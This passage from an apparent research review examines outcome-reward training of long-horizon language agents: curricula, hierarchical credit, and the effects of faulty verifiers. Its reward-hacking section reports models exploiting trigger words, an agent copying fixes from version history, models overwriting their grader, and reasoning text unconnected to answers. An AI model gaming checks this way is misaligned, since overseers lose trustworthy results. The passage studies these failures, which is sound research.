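A final score is therefore a sensible default for a model that already passes a fair share of attempts. It worked on AppWorld from a starting pass rate of 39%, and on TravelPlanner from starting rates of about 7% to 20%. On TravelPlanner, more detailed scores changed the results by only a few points. A detailed score is more useful when the pass rate is a few percent or less, if partial success leads towards complete success. When the pass rate is near zero, even partial credit may fail, and demonstrations or easier tasks may be a better first step.

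Grading every step gave the largest gains but required the most knowledge. A program that can grade every Sokoban move can already play Sokoban. Training a language model on that program's grades makes sense if the skill transfers to other tasks, but transfer was modest in these experiments. Outcome rewards don't require such a program, so they can also be used on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, as long as the model sometimes succeeds.

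## Language-model experiments that vary the length of the task

A direct way to test whether easy judging makes up for the difficulty of a longer task is to lengthen the task and keep the check the same. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, using puzzles where only the number of actions grows and the rules and reasoning stay the same.

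One of the puzzles was Sudoku. A grid with more blank cells takes more actions to fill, but every entry follows the same rules, and a program can check any finished grid almost instantly. Another was Rush Hour, in which the player slides cars around a crowded board until one can drive out. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a summary of the study, the researchers mainly used Qwen3-1.7B and also ran checks on a 4-billion-parameter model.

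Making the puzzles longer was enough to destabilise training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), another summary, reports that training was stable on the two shortest levels and collapsed on the next two, which had about 20 to 30 blank cells. The verifier was equally fast and accurate at every level, so it doesn't account for the difference. Wei's five conditions for an easily trained task are therefore incomplete, at least for a small model.

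Kim and colleagues blame exploration and credit assignment. Exploration explains why a model might never start to learn, since the pass rate falls as q^H, but not why it would improve and then collapse. WisPaper points to the penalty on every action in a failed attempt, including correct ones. These errors in credit cancel on average, but the noise around that average grows with the number of actions, and a run of unlucky updates could damage a skill the agent already had.

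*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) adds another possible cause. In its own Sudoku experiments, agents trained with GRPO took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on, so their horizon grew even though the puzzle stayed the same size. Agents trained with the paper's alternative method, which tries out random changes to the model's parameters instead of relying on randomly chosen actions, stayed close to the shortest solution.

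### Fewer and larger decisions

Kim and colleagues then shortened the horizon without changing the puzzle by letting the agent use macro actions, such as filling three cells in one turn. This stabilised training and raised success rates. WisPaper reports that agents did better when they could choose how many cells to fill than when the number was fixed.

Writing several entries per turn doesn't change how many entries the agent must get right. A grid with 30 blanks needs 30 correct entries whether the agent takes 30 turns or ten. If each entry is correct with the same probability q in both cases, the pass rate is q³⁰ in both. The gain must therefore come from something that depends on the number of turns. An agent that takes fewer turns has fewer chances to write an invalid command and less text to read by the end of the game. The turn may therefore be the right unit for the horizon in this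 experiment, even though the puzzle's difficulty depends on the number of cells.

The researchers also tried sub-goals, such as completing one 3 × 3 box. These shorten the horizon, but they also add checks on unfinished work, which changes how often rewards arrive. Macro actions need no extra checks, so they are better evidence that length itself causes trouble.

Agents trained with a shorter horizon also did better on longer puzzles. According to WisPaper, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 blanks could still solve grids with 45. Kim and colleagues call this horizon generalization. It is not very surprising, because if reliability per step stays the same, success declines gradually with length rather than dropping sharply past the longest puzzles seen in training. For example, a model that gets 97% of entries right fills 30 cells without an error in 40% of attempts and 45 cells in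 25%.

However, reliability per step can fall as tasks get longer. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on demonstrations of four-step workflows until it completed all of them. The model then completed 25% of eight-step workflows and no 16-step ones. Even when every earlier step was correct, it chose the right next action only 69% of the time in eight-step workflows and 50% in 16-step ones. Longer workflows also accumulate more and larger files or other products, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this from the effect of having more steps. Skill may have transferred better in Sudoku because the grid stays the same size. The difference could also come from the training method, since this experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

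WisPaper also mentions a limit on transfer in Sudoku, where agents handled more blanks but struggled with puzzles that required a solving technique they hadn't met in training. The relay theory of Huang and colleagues also leaves open whether training transfers to problems that require a new technique.

### Chains of school problems

Sudoku puzzles come in many lengths, but most mathematics datasets contain only short problems. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, made longer ones by chaining GSM8K questions so that each answer supplies a number for the next question. One of their chains goes roughly like this:

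1. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. How much does she earn?
2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times answer 1. She has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need?
3. James writes a letter to two friends twice a week, and each letter has as many pages as answer 2. How many pages does he write in a year?

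The answers are 10, 5 and 1,040, and the model earns a reward only for 1,040. A program can recalculate each answer when a number changes, so the researchers could make chains of any length without writing new solutions. *R-Horizon* (2025) also combines existing problems into longer chains of dependent problems.

The curriculum trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single questions for 200 updates, then on chains of two for another 200, and so on up to five. The training method was GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Three other runs used the same amount of computing in total but a different selection of lengths. These are the success rates on new chains:

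| Training | 1 question | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single questions only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All five lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Curriculum up to two | 85.9% | 56.2% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

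The curriculum used only outcome rewards and nearly tripled success on chains of four and five. The model was small by current standards.

Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single questions but only 35.1% of pairs, when it should have solved 68.5% of pairs if errors were independent. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require skills of their own, such as keeping track of intermediate values. The gap could also arise because the inserted numbers make the later questions harder. They could have tested this by giving the model the later questions alone, with the numbers already filled in.

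The comparison with other training runs is less convincing than the comparison with no training. Huang et al. and Ran-Milo et al. found that training on a mixture of lengths taught models to solve long problems, but here the mixture cut success on pairs from 35.1% to 12.7%. The untrained model already solved about a third of pairs, so the mixture contained plenty of problems it could learn from. Such a large fall looks more like the result of unstable training than of a missing learning signal, and better settings might have prevented it.

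Motwani and colleagues attribute the poor result of training on chains of five to a lack of useful signal. This overstates the problem, because at a pass rate of 3.6% about a quarter of groups of eight would contain a pass and so give some signal. The experiment shows that a curriculum works, but it doesn't rule out that a well-tuned mixture would work too.

### Transfer and new abilities

Training on chains also improved results on ordinary benchmarks. It raised the average success rate on the 2024 AIME from 5.1% to 10.5%, while standard training on single GSM8K questions raised it to 6.9%. On MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems, the rate rose from 64.2% to 69.2% with chains and to 66.2% with standard training. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain from chains there is between one and two more correct answers per attempt at the whole exam.

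Some gains appeared outside mathematics. Success on propositional logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while standard training reduced it to 12.4%. The score on a test of understanding very long documents rose by only 2.9 points, and performance on geometry and a simulation puzzle got slightly worse.

Motwani and colleagues claim that the curriculum taught the model new abilities. On chains of six to eight questions, which neither model had trained on, the trained model solved many more problems than the base model, even when each had 128 attempts. Earlier experiments had often found that the base model catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts.

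The result is evidence that training extended the range of problems the model could solve in practice. But long chains magnify small gains in reliability. A model that gets each link of an eight-question chain right half the time solves 0.4% of chains in one attempt and 39% within 128 attempts. If its reliability per link rises to 62%, it solves 2.2% in one attempt and 94% within 128. A large gap at 128 attempts could therefore come from the model doing the same things more reliably.

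### What the curriculum saves

Motwani and colleagues also prove that a curriculum can save an exponential amount of data in a simplified model of their chains. They write the chance of getting step j right, after a correct start, as

qⱼ = p · σⱼ

Here p is the model's reliability on a single question, and σⱼ is an additional skill needed at depth j, such as remembering an earlier answer. The chance of getting the first h steps right is

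s_h = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_h

The quality of an update depends on its signal-to-noise ratio, defined in the proof as the squared size of the average update divided by its variance. With N attempts at a task of length h, this ratio is proportional to N · s_h, because an attempt that goes wrong at step 3 carries no information about how to do step 40.

Because s_H shrinks exponentially, training directly on H steps requires exponentially more attempts per update as H grows. The improvement from each update also shrinks exponentially, even with enough attempts to remove the noise.

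The curriculum trains one depth at a time and moves on only when the current step is reliable enough. To finish with a success rate of c, every step has to reach a reliability of 1 − ε, where

ε ≈ −ln(c) / H

By the time the model trains on step k, it usually gets the earlier steps right, so most attempts reach step k. The number of attempts needed per update then grows only as 1/ε, which is proportional to H.

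If a task has 50 steps and the model initially gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets all 50 right about once in 70,000 attempts, and direct training needs batches on roughly that scale. A curriculum that aims for a final success rate of 50% needs an ε of about 0.014, which gives batches on the scale of 72. Both figures ignore constants, but the gap between them is so large that the constants hardly matter.

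The proof assumes that each depth has its own parameters, so training on short chains can't improve the additional skill needed at greater depths. The measured success rates fit this assumption fairly well. Training on pairs multiplied success on pairs by 1.6. If it improved only the first two links, success on all longer chains should rise by the same factor, and it rose by factors of 1.4, 1.8 and 1.75 on chains of three, four and five. Adding chains of three then multiplied success on those three lengths by 1.32, 1.29 and 1.38. Each stage apparently improved its own link, which also raised success on longer chains, but taught the model little about later links.

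Each stage of the curriculum uses outcome rewards, but the curriculum as a whole needs a correct answer for every length from 1 to H. Motwani and colleagues prove that the required number of attempts grows at the same rate with a curriculum as with a reward for each correct step, which makes sense because both rely on checks at every depth. In a chain of school problems, these checks require no extra work because each intermediate answer is known. The need for checks matters more for other tasks, such as writing software, where there is often no way to check half-finished work.

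The chains also make the task longer without requiring the model to plan, because the prompt lists the questions in order. An agent on a real project has to work out the steps as well as carry them out.

Training may not need as many long examples as short ones. Motwani and colleagues compared curricula with the same total number of examples but different shares of each length. A moderate shift towards short chains gave about the same accuracy, although the model had to train on more tokens. A trainer with few long problems can partly make up for the shortage with more computation.

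### Hints and time limits

Trainers who can't make short versions of a task can instead help the agent through the long one. In Agent-RLVR (2025), a method for training coding agents, an agent that fails gets guidance, such as a plan or feedback on its errors, and tries again. The guidance addresses the problem of low pass rates by making successes more common, while the tests still decide whether an attempt succeeds. A model trained this way improved from 9.4% to 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Such guidance isn't always necessary. Golubev and colleagues started from a similar score and reached 39% without it by fine-tuning the model on its own successes before reinforcement learning.

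*Klong* applies a curriculum to tasks that can take an agent more than 12 hours. Its developers generated the tasks from research papers and wrote a marking scheme for each. They first fine-tuned the model on thousands of attempts by a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These attempts were too long to process whole, so the developers cut them into overlapping pieces, each of which included the beginning of the task. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in stages, raising the time limit at each stage.

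A short time limit can work here because a marking scheme can give credit for the parts the agent has finished. With a pass-or-fail test, nearly every attempt that stopped after two hours of a 12-hour task would score zero, and the agent would learn almost nothing from the early stages of training. Growing time limits therefore depend on judging unfinished work, as growing chains do. Because KLong was first trained on demonstrations, it is hard to tell how much of its ability comes from rewards.

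In the Elastic Horizon study, longer limits helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) offers an explanation. It found that command-line agents trained with longer horizons were better at recovering from errors but also kept going when they should have stopped. In several failed attempts, an agent wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue and broke the script while trying to fix it.

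On one text-editing task, a model trained with a medium horizon succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 rounds on average. A model trained with the longest horizon succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23 rounds. Eight attempts are too few to establish a difference in success rate, but the longer runs fit the described behaviour. The agent has to learn when a task is finished, and a longer horizon doesn't teach it to recognise this.

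### Sub-goals that the agent writes

Curricula change which tasks the agent attempts. Hierarchical methods leave the task alone and divide each attempt into segments. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, did this with a single language model that acts as both planner and executor. At every turn, the model reads the current situation and its previous sub-goal, then writes three things in order:

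1. It decides whether to keep the sub-goal or switch to another.
2. It writes a new sub-goal if it has decided to switch, or copies the old one if it hasn't.
3. It chooses an action to carry out.

For a household task such as putting a clean cup in a cabinet, the sub-goals might be to find a cup, clean it and put it away. The model writes these sub-goals in its own words and can revise them at any turn. This differs from the classic options described earlier, which a designer usually chooses from a fixed set.

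HiPER trains a critic to estimate the chance of success both when the agent is about to choose a new sub-goal and when it is working on an existing one. It uses these estimates to calculate separate credit for sub-goals, actions and switches.

Suppose the critic puts the chance of success at 0.40 before the agent chooses a sub-goal, and at 0.45 once it has chosen "find a cup". The agent opens the fridge, which lowers the estimate to 0.35. It then finds a cup on the counter and is ready for a new sub-goal, with an estimate of 0.60. In the simplest version of the method, where credit depends only on the next estimate, the results are:

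| Decision | Calculation | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing "find a cup" | 0.60 − 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Opening the fridge | 0.35 − 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Taking the cup from the counter | 0.60 − 0.35 | +0.25 |

HiPER credits the sub-goal for the whole segment and each action for its own effect. To judge the switch, it compares the 0.60 with the estimate for continuing to look for a cup, which might be 0.30 now that the agent has one. Switching is therefore worth 0.30 more. If the model had a 50% chance of switching, the decision to switch gets half the difference, +0.15, and a decision to continue would have got −0.15.

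Both levels of HiPER learn from the final result through the critic, so it doesn't need the sub-goal checks that a feudal manager uses. But like other methods that redistribute a final reward, it can't start learning without some successes. Peng and colleagues started from models that already solved 8.3% and 14.1% of household tasks.

The paper proves that the credit is correct on average if the critic is perfect and the calculation uses the full return. It also proves that, under similar conditions, credit for actions is no noisier than with PPO's usual method, and less noisy if the sub-goals contain information about future success that the state does not. A real critic makes errors, so the proofs support the design but don't guarantee better training.

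### How much the hierarchy contributed

HiPER reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 83.3% on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GiGPO, the best competing method, reached 90.8% and 75.2%. It gives credit to individual steps by comparing actions that different attempts took from the same state. HiPER also learned faster, passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 updates, while PPO and GRPO took about 140.

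These scores combine a new format for the model's output with a new way of assigning credit. Peng and colleagues separated the two by training the other methods with HiPER's prompt, which asks for a sub-goal at every turn. The ALFWorld results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with sub-goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
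| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | Not applicable | 95.3% |

The prompt alone raised PPO's score by 13.1 points, nearly half the gap between ordinary PPO and HiPER, but it didn't help GRPO, which gives every decision in an attempt the same credit. So writing down a sub-goal seems to help mainly when the training method distinguishes good segments from bad ones. HiPER's lead over GiGPO with the same prompt is only 4.2 points, and GiGPO's three runs had a standard deviation of 3.6, so the advantage of assigning credit separately at each level is uncertain.

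All the methods used the same hyperparameters (the settings that control training), which may have suited some methods better than others. The PPO baseline was at least not unusually weak, since Liu and colleagues got 68.0% with PPO in their own experiments with a model of the same size. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, notes that the whole field has a related difficulty in separating the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

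Peng and colleagues say that HiPER helped most on tasks with several dependent parts. For the smaller model, the largest gain over PPO was on finding an object and examining it under a light, where success rose from 37.5% to 91.7%. Success rose from 56.1% to 91.3% on moving two objects, and from 74.0% to 98.9% on moving one. But PPO already solved 85.6% of the tasks that involved heating an object and putting it away, which also take several stages. That is a higher share than it solved when moving one object, so something other than the number of stages must also affect difficulty.

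*HiMAC* (2026) also separates large decisions from small ones, and it argues that agents without a hierarchy face exponentially growing exploration and pass errors from one step to the next. It also argues that critics for language agents are inefficient to train and prone to diverge when rewards are sparse. HiPER's results are evidence against this as a general rule, because PPO, which uses a critic, beat GRPO by 11.5 points with the sub-goal prompt.

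BEACON, the method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, splits attempts into segments at milestones and adds shaping rewards within each segment for partial progress. This is meant to help with both credit assignment and rare successes. HiPER can't solve the second problem on its own. With BEACON, an agent that always fails at the final step can still get credit for the milestones it reached. But BEACON needs a way to recognise milestones, while in HiPER the model determines where each segment ends.

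### Planning that nobody designed

Outcome rewards may lead models to separate planning from execution even without a special prompt. Peng and colleagues noticed that successful attempts by ordinary trained agents already fell into segments, each with an apparent sub-goal that lasted for several turns. The 2025 paper on HICRA, a training method for reasoning models, describes two phases in training on final answers. Models first become reliable at routine steps such as calculation, and later improve mostly through better planning. HICRA gives extra weight to the tokens that express planning.

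If this is right, it would help explain how an outcome reward can train long attempts. Once the routine steps are nearly always correct, success depends mainly on a few strategic choices, so the effective horizon is much shorter than the number of tokens. Passing and failing attempts in a GRPO group would differ mostly in those choices, so even credit spread uniformly across tokens would reflect them more clearly.

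An observer can find segments in almost any sequence of actions, though, because household tasks have natural stages. An agent has to pick up a cup before cleaning it, whether or not it has a plan. Counting phrases that sound like planning has a similar weakness, since models that write longer solutions will use more of them.

HiPER's switching behaviour is somewhat better evidence. The model switched sub-goals often early in training and later kept them for several turns, although it received no direct reward for keeping them. But a model could also learn to copy the same sub-goal from turn to turn while choosing its actions based only on the situation.

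A stronger test would be to replace the sub-goal "clean the cup" with "put the cup in the cabinet" in the middle of an attempt and leave everything else the same. If the agent's next actions follow the new sub-goal, the planning text affects its behaviour rather than only labelling it. A researcher could also test the condition in HiPER's proof by training two critics, one with the sub-goal as input and one without. If the first predicts success no better than the second, the sub-goals don't carry the extra information that the proof's reduction in noise depends on.

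## Experiments on the judge: wrong checks, slow results and open-ended work

Training on Sudoku became unstable as the grids got longer, even though a program could check every grid perfectly. The reverse experiment keeps the task the same and makes the judge worse. How much this harms training depends heavily on what kind of mistakes the judge makes, although Wei's law implies that the harm should be serious.

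### How a few errors can take over the reward

A verifier gives a false positive when it accepts a wrong result, and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its attempts right, and the tests accept every right attempt but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the tests reward all 20 right ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. So 71% of the rewarded attempts are wrong, even though the tests give the correct verdict 95% of the time.

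If p is the true pass rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + p]

With f at 5%, this gives:

| True pass rate | Rewarded attempts that are wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5% |
| 25% | 13% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 2% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

When success is rare, there are more wrong attempts for the tests to accept and fewer right ones to outweigh them. This problem is especially likely on long tasks, because the success rate can fall exponentially with length while the tests get no stricter. For an agent that succeeds once in a million attempts, these tests would reward about 50,000 wrong attempts for every right one.

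A model can still learn from rewards that mostly go to wrong attempts. In the example, a right attempt always earns the reward and a wrong one earns it only one time in 20, so right attempts get more credit on average. As Rad, Filom and colleagues show in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the average difference in GRPO credit between a right and a wrong attempt is

J / σ, where J = share of right attempts accepted − share of wrong attempts accepted

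and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Here J is 0.95, but the extra rewards raise σ from 0.14 to 0.25, so the difference falls from 7.1 to 3.7, about half of what it would be with perfect tests. Tests that rejected 5% of right attempts and accepted no wrong ones would also have a J of 0.95, but they would reduce the difference by less than 3%. When success is rare, false positives therefore do far more damage than false negatives.

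In this model, training improves the agent if J is positive, has no systematic effect if J is zero, and makes the agent worse if J is negative. Rad and colleagues saw the same turning point when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and randomly changed some of the verdicts. They conclude that a model with a positive J eventually gets as good as one with perfect rewards, and that errors only affect how fast it learns. Real training runs end before the model has caught up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at a J of 0.3 the model reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards.

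### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

The formula assumes that the verifier's errors are random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested how much random error a model can tolerate by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short programming problems and reversing some of the test results. Reversing the results for up to 20% of groups kept the average score within 1 point of clean training, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

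Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every credit in it. If this happens to 20% of groups, the reversed updates cancel another 20%, so the average update points in the same direction with 60% of its strength. Reversing individual attempts did more harm. With 10% of attempts reversed, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though only two runs support the 0.864 figure. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of whole groups, the best score was 0.891.

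A trainer who knows the error rates can partly correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) subtract the false-positive rate from each reward and divide the result by J. In the 2% example, a reward of 1 stays at 1 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.053, so a wrong attempt earns 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.053 = 0 on average. GRPO would undo this correction when it normalises the rewards within each group, so Cai and colleagues apply it to the credits instead. The method doesn't identify which of the 69 rewarded attempts are wrong, so it helps only if the errors aren't concentrated on one kind of attempt.

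Wrong answer keys produce errors of that concentrated kind. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only wrong answers. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the expected format. Earlier experiments had suggested that models learn almost as well from 100% wrong answer keys as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang checked such a key and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right. They removed those answers before training.

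The wrong answers in this key came from the model's own mistakes, so the reward reinforced errors the model already tended to make. Unlike random errors, a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer on every attempt. The corrections of Cai and colleagues didn't help here. Zhu and Kang found a similar problem in a real dataset for translating questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 examples, and five models trained on the original versions were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

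"Destructive" is too strong a word for low error rates, since an answer key with 10% wrong answers lowered performance by only about 1.5 points. The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest, because Plesner and colleagues studied errors that change each time a problem comes up, while Zhu and Kang studied errors that stay the same.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

Software test suites make the same errors each time they run. The data company Snowflake measured how common these errors are for its Arctic-SWE project, which trains coding agents. Snowflake gave an agent the tests and the correct patch for each task and had the agent try to write a plausible but wrong patch that passed. In 5,351 (30%) of the 17,861 tasks that met the usual standards, a wrong patch earned the reward. One task, based on a bug report, was to rename a component from EnumMeta to EnumType. The tests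 checked only that the new name existed, so a one-line patch that made EnumType an alias for EnumMeta passed all 20.

The auditing agent knew the right answer and was trying to fool the tests, so an ordinary agent might rarely write the patches it found. The result therefore doesn't mean that the tests accept 30% of wrong patches.

Snowflake then compared training runs that differed only in their data. At all five checkpoints, the agent trained on 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit, some with rewritten bug reports, scored 1.3 to 7.5 points higher than the agent trained on 7,500 tasks that had failed it. A cleaner comparison used the same 4,889 tasks twice, once with the original tests and once with stronger ones. After 200 training steps, the agent trained with the stronger tests did better on new tasks than the other agent did at any point in 350 steps. But the share of training tasks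 it solved on every attempt was lower, 29.0% instead of 40.9%, because the original tests had accepted fixes that didn't work.

These are a company's results for its own system, but few other experiments change only the judge on long tasks. Gupta and Joshi found no published studies of how verifier errors affect the training of agents.

The faulty tests were still good enough to train on. Snowflake's 4-billion-parameter model improved from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training with unchanged tests from R2E-Gym, a public collection of tasks. Auditors had found that the tests for at least a quarter of the R2E-Gym tasks they examined accept a wrong patch. Training on the 7,500 curated tasks raised the best score only a little further, to 65.0%.

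The software that runs an agent can also cause training to reward mistakes. It often repairs malformed commands, and if the attempt then passes, the malformed commands are rewarded along with the rest of it. At first, Snowflake checked commands only after this repair, and training collapsed in its 42nd pass through 160 practice tasks. Training didn't collapse when Snowflake also checked the model's raw output.

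On much shorter tasks, faulty tests did almost no measurable harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or about 105 automatically generated ones. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new problems, the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the one trained with the generated tests, and the upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. Zhang registered the analysis in advance and ran each version five times, which makes this stronger evidence than a single comparison.

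An audit found verified bugs in just under half of the programs that only the original tests had accepted. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, and they didn't become more common during training even though they were rewarded.

The results may differ from Arctic-SWE's because a mistake in a short function is specific to that function, so rewarding it has little effect on the next problem. A coding agent could learn a habit that is rewarded in many projects, such as stopping once the most obvious symptom of a bug is gone. Neither project tested this explanation, and Zhang's small models trained for only 400 steps.

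### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to produce the errors that its verifier accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately created the conditions for it by training models on arithmetic with checks that wrongly accepted answers containing a trigger word. Gupta and Joshi report that when the trigger was "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean check. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

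The verifier's overall error rate doesn't predict these outcomes well, because a trigger that the model rarely uses at first causes few errors before training. GRPO reinforces any feature, such as a correct step or the word "python", that is more common among rewarded attempts than among all attempts.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe how reward can rise while true success falls. If the verifier accepts 50% of attempts and 10% of those are hacks, true success is 45%. If it later accepts 70% and half of those are hacks, the reward has risen by 20 points but true success has fallen to 35%.

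They identify two forces behind such growth. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted attempts, so the more common they are, the more the update favours them. The update also favours hacks if they show more strongly the features that distinguish right attempts from rejected ones. For example, if right patches tend to be shorter than rejected ones and hacks are shorter still, an update towards shorter patches favours hacks most. The second force can also work against hacks and, if strong enough, shrink their share.

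Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can reliably detect hacks from the verifier's verdicts and the rest of the training record alone. Training responds only to the verdicts, so the record would look the same if every accepted attempt were right. The theorem doesn't rule out detection by someone who reads the attempts and knows the task, because that person brings in new information. In the paper's experiments, including one with a language model, auditing some of the accepted attempts reduced hacks and increased correct answers.

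Language-model judges are often easier to fool than programs that check answers. Gupta and Joshi describe one judge that accepted answers because they opened with phrases that sound like reasoning. The model trained against it ended up writing "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Agents have more ways to cheat because they can explore their surroundings. In one of Snowflake's runs, the share of attempts in which the agent searched the project's version history, where the real fix was stored, rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps. Snowflake had to delete the history and block internet access, because a copied fix does repair the bug and so would pass stronger tests too.

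Low pass rates may make hacking more likely. In experiments where a model could overwrite the program that graded it, Gupta and Joshi report that hacking took hold most readily when honest rewards were scarce, and they are often scarce in long tasks. A perfect check can help even if it is impractical to use all the time, but it may have to run often. In the experiments with trigger words, using a perfect check at every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step.

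### Right answers without the reasoning

An agent that copies a fix gets the right result in a way the trainer didn't intend. A model that writes out its reasoning before an answer can do something similar, because an outcome reward depends only on the answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the causal importance and sufficiency of a model's written reasoning. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at each point and checked how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. If the answer was already settled after the first few words, the rest of the text had little effect on it. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and asked a second model to work out the answer from the remaining text, once with the original question and once without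 it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the second model gave the same answer both times.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzles and other short tasks. Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both measures were low after training, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. The model could probably solve these tasks without written reasoning, so the reward did not favor keeping it.

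Both properties did improve reliably on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. This suggests that outcome rewards support useful reasoning when a model needs it to succeed, as it presumably does on most long tasks. Fine-tuning on a small set of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning also improved both properties. Adding rewards for the two properties did too, without reducing accuracy. The results show that a correct answer is weak evidence that the model reached it through the steps it wrote. The models were small and the tasks short, so the results don't establish how often the problem occurs in large agents.

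### Objective results that arrive late

One of Wei's conditions is that a result can be checked in seconds, but some objective results take months to arrive. The outcome of an election is clear once the votes are counted, yet a training run can't wait for it after every update.

Forecasting models usually learn from the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% has a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is c and the forecast is f, the average penalty is

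(f − c)² + c(1 − c)

The first term is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. The second is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove. Even a perfect forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21. A single result is therefore a noisy guide to how good a forecast is, but the noise averages out over many questions, so the score favours accurate probabilities.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market, together with news headlines. It matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, and its probabilities were much better calibrated, meaning that events it rated at 70% happened closer to 70% of the time. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), which introduces a live forecasting environment, the training data included more than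 110,000 questions. The model received the information it used in the prompt, so training didn't teach it what information to look for.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that does its own searching. They used just over 2,100 questions that had already been settled, and they blocked information published after each question's cutoff date. Calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and the agent made 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8. It also beat four leading models that used the same tools. One of them was Claude Opus 4.5, which newer Claude models had replaced by the time the paper appeared.

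Using questions that have already been settled removes the wait, but reliable judging then depends on the date filter. If the filter misses a later news story, the agent can copy the result from it, much as Snowflake's agent copied fixes from the version history.

The method also relies on the fact that a forecast in a training run doesn't change what happened, so a trainer can score any number of forecasts against the same past event. A business plan or a medical treatment affects the outcome, and we can observe only the outcome of the option that someone chose. Afifi and colleagues' agent also took only a few actions before each forecast. Its success shows that outcome rewards can work despite a long wait for the result, which is a different problem from a long sequence of actions.

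### Free-form answers with a reference

Outside mathematics and code, a correct answer can often be worded in many ways. A program that compares text would reject "heart attack" if the answer key had "myocardial infarction", but a language model could recognise that they mean the same thing.

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this ability to train a 7-billion-parameter model on university exam questions from fields such as medicine, law and economics. A second model of the same size compared each answer with an expert's. With one training method, the trained model scored 24.2% when the reward came from the rule-based check, 27.3% when it came from the second model's yes-or-no verdict, and 31.2% when it came from the second model's confidence.

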